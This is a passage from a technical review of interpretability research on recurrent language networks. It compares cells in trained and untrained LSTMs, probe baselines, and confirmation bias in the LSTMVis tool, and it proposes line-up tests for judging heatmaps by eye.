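| Counts on an untrained network's states | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Counts on a trained network's states | 0.14 | 0.51 |

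Training barely helped on the laser sequence. The untrained network's states typically gave the correct symbol a probability of about 0.79, compared with about 0.82 for the trained network. On the nested language, training closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the untrained network's score and the best possible score of 0.477.

This is good evidence for the prediction about cells, since a quotation or comment cell could help with tasks like matching a distant opening bracket. But the evidence is indirect, because the counts used all 16 units together. More than half of the nested strings also had only two or four symbols, so a short memory was enough for much of the language.

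Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with a variable memory length Markov model and with the same network before training. Karpathy and colleagues made a comparison similar to the first, using a simpler 20-gram model, but they showed no heatmaps from an untrained network.

### The observer's share

Some of the structure that researchers find in a network depends on how they observe it. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) criticised dividing a network's states into regions and reading off a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. In one of the paper's examples, an observer looks at a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals and writes *l* if a white dot on the wheel is on the left and *r* if it is on the right. At any constant speed, the runs of *r*'s and *l*'s differ in length by at most one.

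Kolen then collects such runs from wheels of many speeds and treats them as the sentences of a language. Describing that language requires a context-free grammar, the type that can match opening brackets with closing ones. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language requires a more powerful type of grammar. The wheels are unchanged, so the apparent complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

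The same can happen with a single unit's activity. In the `to be or` example, a cut-off of 0.6 picks out only the spaces, while a cut-off of 0.12 also picks out the *b* and *e* of *be* and the *o* of *or*, so one researcher would call the unit a space detector and another would say it marks the beginnings of words.

Kolen concluded from these problems that researchers should stop describing such networks in terms of information-processing states and treat them as continuous dynamical systems. Tiňo and colleagues accept that clusters appear before training but call them meaningful because they help predict the next symbol. Their approach is easier to apply to cells because it relies on a measurement rather than an argument about the right description. It doesn't show whether the network itself uses the clusters, because the researchers made the predictions from their own counts.

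### Larger random weights

Everything so far assumes that the random network is a contraction. Designers of echo state networks deliberately rely on this. They leave a large recurrent network at its random weights and train only the output layer, which takes much less computation than training the whole network. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, explain that the random part must have the echo state property. This means that the influence of its starting state dies out, so its current state depends only on the inputs it has received. Designers can check for this property by making sure that each step shrinks the distance between states.

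They also show that a random network with enough units and a flexible enough output layer can compute any function of a fixed number of recent symbols. If a probe succeeds in finding a property of the last few characters, that is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned it. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) connect echo state networks with the need for random baselines in their work on speech.

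With larger weights, the memory of a random network may not fade at all. Consider a single unit with a weight of 2 from its own previous value, so that $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + v)$, where *v* is the push from the current character. Without input, the unit can rest at 0.96 or −0.96. As long as every push is smaller than about 0.53, it will stay on its side of zero indefinitely, so it can easily hold its state for 230 characters. But it can't track quotations. If a quotation mark pushes it strongly upward, the opening mark switches it on, and the closing mark gives the same upward push and leaves it on. To track quotations, random weights would also have to make the closing mark switch the unit off, which is much less likely than a long memory alone.

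Large weights can also make a network chaotic, so that tiny differences grow. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen gives an example with three tanh units and weights as large as 2, chosen by hand rather than at random. After 50 steps, a thousand starting states within 0.01 of a common point had spread across the network's whole range. Two passages with the same ending can leave such a network in very different states, so its states no longer group by recent characters.

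Whether weights are small enough to guarantee contraction depends on the number of units, because each unit adds up contributions from all the others. Tiňo and colleagues started their weights between −0.5 and 0.5, but their network had only 16 logistic units, so each step multiplied distances by less than about 0.6. In a simple tanh network with 512 units, weights between −0.08 and 0.08 allow *W* to stretch some distances to about 2.1 times their length, so the bound no longer guarantees contraction.

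An LSTM layer of 512 cells with those weights still forgets quickly if its forget gates are at 0.5. With a forget bias of 1, the approximation used above suggests that the slowest pattern across the layer shrinks by less than 1% per character. Over a third of it would remain after 130 characters, even though each cell's forget gate alone would have erased that cell's value long before. The pattern would be spread thinly over many cells, so no single cell is likely to look like a quotation cell, but a probe that combines all the cells might find it. For large networks, the bound is a poor substitute for measuring the untrained network, as researchers have done with random LSTMs since 2018.

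## Trained and untrained networks compared

If the argument about small random weights is right, an untrained network should have units that respond to recent characters but none that hold a value for long. Testing this requires applying the same measure to a trained network and an untrained copy. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2018, but nearly all used probes on whole layers. Only one of the studies below compared single units.

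### Single units in a translation network

Sellam and colleagues compared the word-level English–German translation network in which they had counted units for verbs and punctuation with an untrained network of the same design. In each network, they correlated all 1,000 encoder units with 46 part-of-speech tags and seven types of phrase, such as noun phrases and verb phrases.

The units mentioned earlier that tracked full stops, commas and sentence length were all in the trained network, and the untrained one had no high correlations. An untrained network with a short memory could hardly have a unit for sentence length, because after a few words its state barely depends on how many words came before.

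Sellam and colleagues also trained classifiers on all 1,000 units together. Classifiers trained on the untrained network did well on a few simple labels, such as the full stop, and poorly on almost all the more abstract ones. Those trained on the trained network did far better on noun phrases, verb phrases, numbers, adverbs and past-tense verbs. The untrained units together carried enough information to identify full stops, although none of them correlated highly with any label.

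This is the most direct evidence here that training creates clean units, and because it covers every unit, cherry-picking can't explain it. But it comes from one trained network and one untrained network, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between sets of random weights. It is also weak evidence about networks that read characters, because their small alphabet makes an untrained unit much more likely to respond mainly to one punctuation mark. And the comparison used a fixed list of 53 labels, while a person looking at heatmaps can accept any label they think of.

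Sellam and colleagues followed one character network through training, an LSTM that completes database queries. They saved it before training, after one pass through the training queries and after four passes. These versions predicted the next character correctly 1.1%, 41% and 45% of the time. Sellam and colleagues conclude that the network began to learn the main clauses of the query language during the first pass. They base this on scores for the whole layer, which they published only for a few of the best-matched labels, so scores for a typical label may have changed less.

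### Why a layer can succeed without a clean unit

A probe can add up evidence that is too weak to notice in any one unit. Suppose that a property holds at half of the positions in a text, and that each of 400 units is slightly more active at those positions, by 0.2 standard deviations. By the formulas given earlier, each unit's correlation with the property is only 0.10, and a threshold on one unit classifies 54% of positions correctly. If the rest of each unit's variation is independent of the others, adding up all 400 units separates the two groups by

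$$0.2 \times \sqrt{400} = 4$$

standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of about 98%. The probe is nearly perfect, yet a heatmap of any single unit would look like noise.

A second argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the state *h*. Take a trained network with a perfect quotation cell, and multiply every recorded state by a rotation matrix *R*. The signal from that one cell can now spread over all the coordinates, leaving no clean unit. But a probe with the weights $Rw$ gives exactly the same answers as before, because

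$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

The probe's accuracy is therefore the same with a clean unit and without one. (An L1 penalty breaks this symmetry by making it cheaper to put all the weight on one unit, which is how Radford and colleagues could use a probe to find the sentiment neuron.)

A probe's failure is more informative about single units than its success. Setting a threshold on one unit is the same as using a linear probe that gives every other unit a weight of zero, so with enough training data, a probe on the whole layer should do at least as well as the layer's best unit. Because the probe on the untrained translation network scored poorly on phrases, it is very unlikely that any of the network's units cleanly followed noun phrases. The good score on full stops does not show whether the network had a full-stop unit.

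### Parts of speech from random LSTMs

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, measured how much information a probe can extract from networks with random weights. They trained LSTMs on four tasks: translating English into German, predicting the next word, predicting the next sentence and reproducing the input sentence. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences. Most of the networks read each sentence in both directions, with 500 units per direction in each layer. They compared these with two untrained networks whose random weights were between −0.1 and 0.1.

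Their probe was a small neural network that received the LSTM's state at one word and predicted that word's part of speech from 45 possibilities. In a harder version, it predicted the word's supertag, one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with the words around it. They also measured the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag, without using a network. The table shows accuracy in percent for the best LSTM layer of each kind of network.

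| Task and share of tagged data used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best translation network | Best next-word network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 83.9 |

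With all the tagged data, the untrained LSTM is 3.2 points less accurate than the best trained network at tagging parts of speech. This gap understates the difference, because the untrained LSTM makes about twice as many errors (6.2% against 3.0%) and the word alone is enough for 89.9% accuracy. With 1% of the data, the gap grows to about 20 points, and the untrained LSTM does worse than a baseline that picks the most frequent tag.

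Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. A random LSTM's state encodes the current word and its neighbours, so a probe trained on plenty of tagged text can learn which tags go with which combinations of words. To check that the state encodes nearby words, they trained other probes to identify one from about 1,000 options. These probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained network. Training thus seems to make grammatical categories easier to read from the state but the exact neighbouring words harder to recover.

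Not all training helps with grammar. The networks trained to reproduce their input reached at most 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained networks.

The amount of data a probe needs is a better indicator of clean units than its final accuracy. If one unit closely tracked a part of speech, a probe would need only enough examples to find that unit and set a threshold. But a probe could also learn quickly from a strong signal spread across many units, so the trained networks' good results with 1% of the data don't show that they have clean units.

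Parts of speech can be predicted more accurately from the first layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs (93.8%) than from the second (90.5%). Other researchers had already found this pattern in a trained translation network. It could suggest that training puts simple grammar in the lower layer, but the network's design may be enough to produce it.

### Scores that come from the input or the task

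Random networks do even better when their inputs are already trained. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) gave random encoders pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Each encoder turned a sentence into 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier used these for ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether two sentences have the same meaning. The best random encoder on each task scored an average of 1.7 points below InferSent, an LSTM trained on a large set of human-labelled sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors.

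One of the random encoders was an LSTM. Another multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, ignoring word order. Both averaged 81.8 over the ten tasks, compared with 84.5 for InferSent. On average, then, the LSTM's random recurrent connections gave no advantage over the simpler method, and most of the score came from the pretrained word vectors.

Wieting and Kiela also tested for particular properties of a sentence:

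| Property | Random, ignoring order | Random LSTM | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 97.1 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Whether its main subject is singular or plural | 81.5 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 49.8 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

A probe can tell singular from plural subjects with 84% accuracy using a random LSTM, largely because word vectors already distinguish *boy* from *boys*. That doesn't mean the random LSTM has a unit that stores the subject's number until the verb arrives, like the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found. The classifier also receives the whole sentence at once, so the network doesn't need to store anything until a particular word.

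In other cases random weights do well because the task is easy. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, studied LSTMs that predict from a student's earlier answers whether the next answer will be correct. They compared fully trained networks with networks whose recurrent weights stayed random and whose output layer alone was trained. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a network rates a question the student gets right above one the student gets wrong. On all six datasets, the network with random recurrent weights scored only 0.02 or 0.03 below the fully trained one. On one version of a dataset called ASSISTments, it scored 0.79 and the trained network 0.82. An older statistical model scored 0.63, so the network with random recurrent weights had 0.16 of the trained network's 0.19 lead over that model.

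The trained network did better on every dataset, and two networks can get similar scores in different ways, so Ding and Larson go too far in concluding that training doesn't properly teach the network its recurrent connections. Another of their experiments suggests why random weights do so well. They gave the trained network a long run of correct answers on a single skill, and after about 20 answers its internal activity was nearly the same whichever of three skills they had chosen. This activity seems to track the student's general ability more than individual skills. A random network also has a fading memory of recent right and wrong answers, which would be enough for much of that tracking. A unit whose activity rises after correct answers is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the untrained network lacks such a unit.

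### Short sounds and whole utterances

Chrupała and colleagues compared three trained speech networks with untrained copies, using both short and long stretches of speech. Two of the networks are recurrent: one transcribes speech and the other matches spoken captions to pictures. The third is a transformer, a non-recurrent network, that transcribes speech.

Chrupała and colleagues used one probe to predict the phoneme, the basic speech sound, from the network's state at a single moment. In the recurrent networks, this probe did nearly as well on the untrained copy as on the trained one. In another test, they averaged the states over a whole utterance and predicted which phonemes it contained. These predictions were better for the trained networks than for the untrained ones from the first recurrent layer onward. They note that with only the first probe, they would have concluded that training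 has little effect on how recurrent networks represent speech sounds.

They attribute the first result to the way a random recurrent layer mixes the current sound with the sounds just before it, which can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to separate. Consistent with this, phonemes were easier to predict from higher layers than from lower ones in the untrained recurrent networks, but not in the untrained transformer, which lacks recurrent connections.

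Part of the gap between trained and random networks in the second result comes from averaging. When Chrupała and colleagues averaged a random network's states over an utterance, the averages were close to zero and carried little information, though the individual states may still have contained it. Neither test shows whether one unit can hold a value across an utterance, as a quotation cell does across a quotation.

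Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, come closer to testing memory in a recurrent network. They trained small networks, with 12 units in the basic version, to predict the next letter in long runs of E interrupted by the "words" AB, ABCD and CDAB. The letters CD are followed by E when they end the word ABCD but by A when they begin CDAB, so a network that retains only the last two letters can't reliably predict what follows CD.

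To count a network's states, Wu and colleagues grouped each unit's values into a few numbered clusters and wrote the state at each moment as a string of cluster numbers, one per unit. Over ten runs, the trained networks had more distinct states and more recurring sequences of states than the untrained ones, though Wu and colleagues caution that the clustering method may have inflated the number of recurring sequences. They argue that training creates extra states to separate contexts. This agrees with the contraction argument, which implies that an untrained network should be in similar states after any two passages ending in CD. But each state is a pattern across all the units, so the result could hold even if no single unit follows the context.

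### Descriptions that fit random transformers

Recent work on larger models has found that a feature can be easy to describe without being learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. A language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well a language model could use it to recognise where the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random versions. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

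Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens (words or word fragments), while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Even without training, a model can have a feature accurately described as "active on the word *cheese*", or a character cell that is active on spaces. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that training produced the features, but they don't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless.

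### Which comparison answers which question

These studies used several kinds of baseline, or null, and each kind suits a different question. The table also includes shuffled trained weights and random directions. None of the recurrent-network studies above used these two baselines on single units, but a researcher could apply them to LSTM cells.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Question |
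|---|---|---|
| Gives the network fresh random weights | Design, text and labels | Could the pattern appear without training? |
| Shuffles the trained weights within each table | Also the sizes of the trained weights | Does the pattern depend on how training arranged the weights, or only on their sizes? |
| Shifts or shuffles the labels | Network and text | How well would an unrelated label fit? |
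| Replaces single units with random directions in the state | Trained network, text and labels | Does the property line up with single units? |

The difference between fresh and shuffled weights matters especially for LSTMs, because training can change how long a cell remembers. A cell with fresh weights near zero forgets within a few characters. If training raises the forget gate's bias to 5, the gate stays at about σ(5) = 0.993, and the cell still has about half of its value after 100 characters, provided that the gate's other inputs stay small. If the researcher shuffles the connection weights but leaves the biases in place, many cells will still change slowly and could appear to track long passages. If a trained cell looks cleaner than these, long memory alone doesn't explain the difference.

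Heap and colleagues found that the choice of random weights for the untrained network affects the results. They compared the Pythia models' original starting weights with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones. On several measures, the models with matched weights were more like the trained models.

Changing the labels tests whether a cell matches a label by chance, but it can't show whether training produced the match. A real quotation cell should pass the shift test described earlier, but so would an untrained cell that responds to spaces, if the label were "space". For a probe, the researcher can instead give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and see how well the probe learns the tags. A high score would show that the probe can memorise words, which was Zhang and Bowman's concern.

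Comparing single units with random directions, which are sums of all the units with random weights, tests whether single units are special. Suppose that one of 512 cells follows quotations perfectly, with a correlation of 1, and that all the cells vary equally and independently. A typical random direction would then have a correlation of about 1/√512, or 0.04, with quotations, and the best of 512 such directions would reach only about 0.14. If the network instead spread the information evenly over all its cells, each cell would have a correlation of about 0.04, no better than a random direction. This comparison would be a good test of the suggestion by Radford and colleagues that an LSTM's gates make it more likely to store properties in single cells.

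Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a related test to trained transformers. A sparse autoencoder normally learns both when each feature is active and which direction in the model's state it represents. They fixed one of these at random, or let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones; 0.69 compared with 0.72 for finding known concepts; and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output.

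Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores can't certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Their loosest version isn't fully random, because each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. The language models were also fully trained, so the result concerns the method for finding features and doesn't show whether training the language model created them.

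### The count that is missing

None of these studies repeated the original exercise by showing people heatmaps from trained and untrained character networks, without telling them which was which, and counting the cells they called clean. Karpathy's estimate of 5% therefore still has no figure from untrained networks to compare with.

Comparing trained and untrained networks would take few resources. A researcher could train several LSTMs on *War and Peace*, keep a copy of each network's starting weights, and use the same passages to make heatmaps of every cell before and after training. The colours would need rescaling for each cell, because otherwise an untrained network's small values would reveal which heatmaps were its own. Viewers would see all the heatmaps in random order, along with some mismatched ones to measure their false-alarm rate. If they judged 5% of the cells interpretable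 in a trained network of 512 cells and 2% in its untrained copy, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, treating the cells as independent. One pair of networks might be enough to detect a difference of that size, but the researcher would need several pairs to learn how much it varies.

The viewers should also label each cell they accept, because the totals alone could mislead. An untrained network might have as many acceptable cells as a trained one, all of them tracking spaces, full stops or other recent characters. If only the trained networks had cells that track quotations and position in the line, training would have changed what the acceptable cells track but not their number.

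## Do viewing tools lead people to confirm their guesses?

LSTMVis, which Strobelt and colleagues put online in June 2016, is faster than looking through heatmaps one cell at a time. The user marks a phrase that the network might treat specially. The tool finds the units that are active throughout the phrase, then looks for other passages in which the same units are active. A search that starts from a guess and returns similar examples could easily encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits an existing guess.

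No published experiment appears to have measured whether LSTMVis leads people to confirm their guesses. The best available evidence comes from the tool's algorithm, its makers' experience with it, and experiments on people who used other tools.

### From one phrase to fifty matches

LSTMVis plots one line per unit above a text, and the line's height at each word is the unit's value there. The user drags across a range of words and sets a threshold ℓ. A unit counts as "on" at a word if its value is at least ℓ. The tool keeps the set of units that are on at every word in the range, called $S_1$. The user can also require the units to be off at the word just before the range, the word just after it, or both.

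Suppose a user suspects that some units track noun phrases and selects "the old house" in "saw the old house burn". The values below are invented.

| Unit | saw | the | old | house | burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.3, $S_1$ contains units 1, 2 and 3. Unit 4 is excluded because it responds to *the* but is off again by *old*, and unit 5 because it turns on one word too late. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes unit 3. If the user also requires the units to be off at *saw*, only unit 1 remains.

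The tool then searches the rest of the text, which typically has more than a million words. For a candidate passage that runs from word *a* to word *b*, it collects the units that are on throughout:

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for every } t \text{ from } a \text{ to } b\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit *c* at word *t*. The tool ranks the candidates by how many units $S_1$ and $S_2$ share. It breaks ties first by the number of additional units that are on, with fewer ranking higher, and then by passage length. The user sees the top 50.

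| Passage | Units on at 0.3 | Rank at 0.3 | Units on at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a new car | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| his brother | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 2 |
| will sell | 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| three large banks | 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the tool showed only the top two of these passages, the user would see two noun phrases at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 the best match would be a verb phrase. At neither threshold would the user see "three large banks", a noun phrase for which the suspected noun-phrase units mostly stay off.

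### What the matches leave out

LSTMVis finds passages by the activity of the selected units, not by the user's label, so the user has some chance of finding out that a guess is wrong. If the units also respond to verbs, verb phrases can appear in the list even if the user didn't think to look for them.

This is an advantage over procedures in which people choose their own examples. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses one such procedure from human psychology, in which the player tries to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The player proposes a set, learns whether it satisfies the rule, and guesses again. If the rule is "rising numbers" and the player's guess is "numbers rising by two", every set that fits the guess also satisfies the rule, so the player can keep getting confirmations. Only a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 10, can show that the guess is too narrow.

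LSTMVis can help users see that a label is too narrow, but it is poor at showing them that a label is too broad. If a user labels some units "noun phrases" and the units respond only to noun phrases about money, all the matches will still be noun phrases. The user would have to notice what else the matches have in common, because they never include the noun phrases on which the units stay off.

The list can also look much more specific to one kind of passage than any of the units behind it. Suppose $S_1$ contains seven units, each on throughout 30% of noun phrases and 15% of other passages, independently of the rest. In a text with 200,000 noun phrases and 800,000 other candidate passages, all seven would be on together in about 44 noun phrases (0.3⁷ × 200,000) and one other passage. The top of the list would therefore consist almost entirely of noun phrases. But the seven units would be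 on together in only about one noun phrase in 4,600, and each unit would be on in twice as many other passages as noun phrases. A researcher who took the list as evidence that any of the seven was a noun-phrase unit would be wrong.

Being able to adjust the search adds to the problem. Ten threshold settings and four rules about the neighbouring words make 40 possible searches for one phrase in one layer. Many of these would give similar lists, but each is another opportunity for a chance match, on top of those from trying many labels. LSTMVis stores a view's settings in its web address, so other people can replay that search, but they can't see the searches the user abandoned.

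### The noun-phrase example

Strobelt and colleagues' main example with real text uses a network with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. They selected "a very marked improvement", and the matches they show are all noun phrases, beginning with different words. Selecting "has invited" mostly returned the beginnings of verb phrases. They report that selecting noun phrases in general led to "almost entirely noun phrase matches" but give no count.

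Even a count would need to be compared with the count for random runs of words. Suppose 45 of the 50 matches were noun phrases. If 20% of random runs of the same lengths were noun phrases, a random list of 50 would contain about ten, and 45 would be far more than chance could explain. But a viewer who also accepted fragments of noun phrases might accept 80% of random runs. A random list would then contain about 40 accepted runs, and 45 would be less than two standard deviations higher.

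A second comparison would use random sets of units from the same network. If these also matched mostly noun phrases, the units in $S_1$ would not be special. Repeating the search in an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the result depends on training. Untrained units respond mainly to particular recent words, so their matches should tend to repeat words from the selection. The published matches contain a variety of words, which suggests that training matters, though Strobelt and colleagues didn't test an untrained network.

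They write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis" and is meant to provide clues for further analysis, some of which they did outside the tool. They took every phrase of two or more words in a part of the corpus where people had marked the phrases, found the set of units that were on throughout each one, and plotted the sets in two dimensions with principal component analysis. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate groups.

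This is much better evidence than the list of matches because it includes the phrases a search would have missed. But it still comes from a plot with no score and no untrained baseline. Noun phrases and verb phrases also contain different words, so the groups could separate because the units respond to those words, even if no unit tracks the phrase as a whole.

### How people used LSTMVis

The design gives users several ways to find out that they are wrong. Strobelt and colleagues list refining a hypothesis among the tool's goals and say this may mean rejecting it. Users can also display annotations below the text, such as each word's part of speech, and colour the matches by them. A user who expects noun phrases can then check the matches against someone else's labels instead of relying on an impression.

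Some users found things they were probably not looking for. A genomics researcher used LSTMVis on a network trained on a DNA sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs. They noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned part of the network. These faults led to changes in later experiments.

The makers also report that single units with a clear meaning were rare in their text and biological data, with "a few exceptions (quotes, brackets, and commas)". They had trained and explored many networks and had good reason to want clear examples, so this counts against the idea that the tool makes people see meaningful units everywhere. However, they give neither a number of units nor a criterion, so the result can't be compared with the counts from other studies. The results for music were clearer. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock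 and pop songs, some units became active at the start of a common chord progression and stayed active until it resolved.

Their simplest test is less clear. They trained a network on nested brackets up to four deep, in which every digit gives the current depth, and selected an opening bracket followed by a 4. Several units were on there and elsewhere at the fourth level. Sellam and colleagues suspected that units in a similar network had learned to recognise the digit instead of the depth. In the LSTMVis example, the units also seemed to be on for an empty pair of brackets, which contains no 4, so recognising the digit can't fully explain their activity. Removing the digits from the text would be a better test.

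Strobelt and colleagues recorded how the public used their website but not whether users drew correct conclusions. About 5,600 people visited in the first week. Over 300 days, about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those used the datasets from the introductory video and explored no further. Many tried to reproduce the video's examples, which may reflect confirmation bias or just the normal way people learn a new tool.

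### How often people are wrong with other tools

The most relevant figure on false discoveries comes from a study of ordinary data analysis, *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). Participants used a tool to make charts from artificial datasets. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the findings that participants reported were false.

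Garg and Wang's lecture slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (2022), explain the design. Participants explored invented data about shopping or sleep and noted anything they found. The researchers also used video, eye tracking and interviews to identify comparisons participants made but did not report. On average, each person reported about 5.5 findings and made another 22 comparisons without reporting them, so someone reading only the reported findings would have known about a fifth of the comparisons.

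The 60% figure depends partly on how rare real patterns were. The sleep data had ten variables, and only five of the 45 possible pairs were truly related. Someone who picked pairs at random would have been wrong 89% of the time. Clean cells may be just as rare in a recurrent network.

Statistical checks removed most of the errors. When the researchers tested the reported findings on the data participants had already seen, 11% of those that passed were false. The figure was 4.6% with new data, and 6% with the old data when they corrected for every comparison, including the unreported ones. Someone browsing cells could run equivalent checks by testing the label on a new passage, or by recording every cell and label considered and correcting for all of them.

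The experiment may have made people seem more prone to false findings than they are. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, point out that participants had no incentive to avoid such errors and that the charts didn't show uncertainty. They also mention an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions about data and were wrong at most 25% of the time.

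Sarma and colleagues' own experiment dealt with both criticisms. They paid 180 people to judge 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time, each showing the profits of 20 of a region's 200 shops. Participants had to decide which regions made a profit on average. They gained 50 points for correctly identifying a profitable region and lost 150 for calling an unprofitable region profitable. The researchers chose these values so that the best strategy would keep false discoveries to 25% or less.

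The false discovery rate was above 25% with every type of chart. People who saw only the individual data points made more false positives than a simple statistical test with no correction for the number of charts. Those whose charts also showed the uncertainty in the average did better than that test but worse than a standard corrected one. A heatmap resembles the charts with only individual data points, since it displays raw values without showing how easily the pattern could arise by chance.

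These experiments measure false discoveries in general. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to studying confirmation bias. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. They had planted problems in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything suspicious about the spike. One participant wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

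Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as likely as the others to consider it ready for use and no more likely to voice suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of respondents could accurately describe what its score axis measured.

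It is unclear how well these results carry over to LSTMVis. Both tools in the study worked on tables of data, and neither showed a network's internal activity. More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to approve the model. LSTMVis is intended for people who design and train networks, so its users may do better, but they may also have stronger expectations about what a network should have learned.

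Newer studies of how people label a network's features include some examples that were not chosen for activating the feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people described two image features, one that responded to leafless branches and one that responded to water, after seeing five of the pictures that activated each most strongly. They then predicted where each feature would be active in ten more pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The random pictures can show that a label is too broad, which strongly activating pictures alone can't do. However, the researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". That answer is sometimes correct, so a study meant to measure false labels should keep it.

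Having a language model do the labelling, as some researchers now do for sparse autoencoder features, doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Failing to Falsify* tested eleven language models on the number game, and the models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of trying to disprove it. Instructions to consider counterexamples, for example, raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. LSTMVis could prompt its users in a similar way by showing 50 random passages that have the user's label next to the 50 best matches. DeepBase avoids the problem by scoring each unit on the whole test set.

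### A line-up of heatmaps

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) describes a test for patterns that people find by eye, based on the police line-up. The researcher makes 19 plots of data that contain no real pattern, hides the real plot among them, and asks a viewer which of the 20 looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern either, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5% level. The researcher doesn't have to specify the pattern in advance, which suits heatmaps because people often think of a label only after seeing the picture.

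To test a quotation cell, a researcher could hide its heatmap among 19 heatmaps from untrained networks. All 20 would show the same passage, with the colours rescaled for each cell. A random guess would pick the trained cell 5% of the time.

The untrained cells have to be selected in the same way as the trained one. Suppose a researcher takes the most quotation-like of 512 trained cells and hides it among 19 cells drawn at random from untrained networks. If training had changed nothing, all 531 cells would be equally likely to be the most quotation-like, so the chance that it was the researcher's choice would be 512/531, or 96%. A careful viewer would nearly always pick that cell, and the researcher would wrongly credit training. To bring the chance back to 5%, the researcher should take the most quotation-like cell from each of 19 untrained networks. The researcher could select the cells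 by a fixed rule, such as the highest correlation with the quotation labels on a different passage.

The test works only if the viewer has not seen the real heatmap before. Buja and colleagues note that an analyst can take it only once, because the real plot will look familiar the second time. Anyone who remembers the quotation cell from Karpathy's blog post would be a poor judge of that cell.

Several viewers make the test stronger. If *K* people each have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, the probability that *k* or more of them do so is

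$$\sum_{i=k}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\, 0.05^i\, 0.95^{K-i}$$

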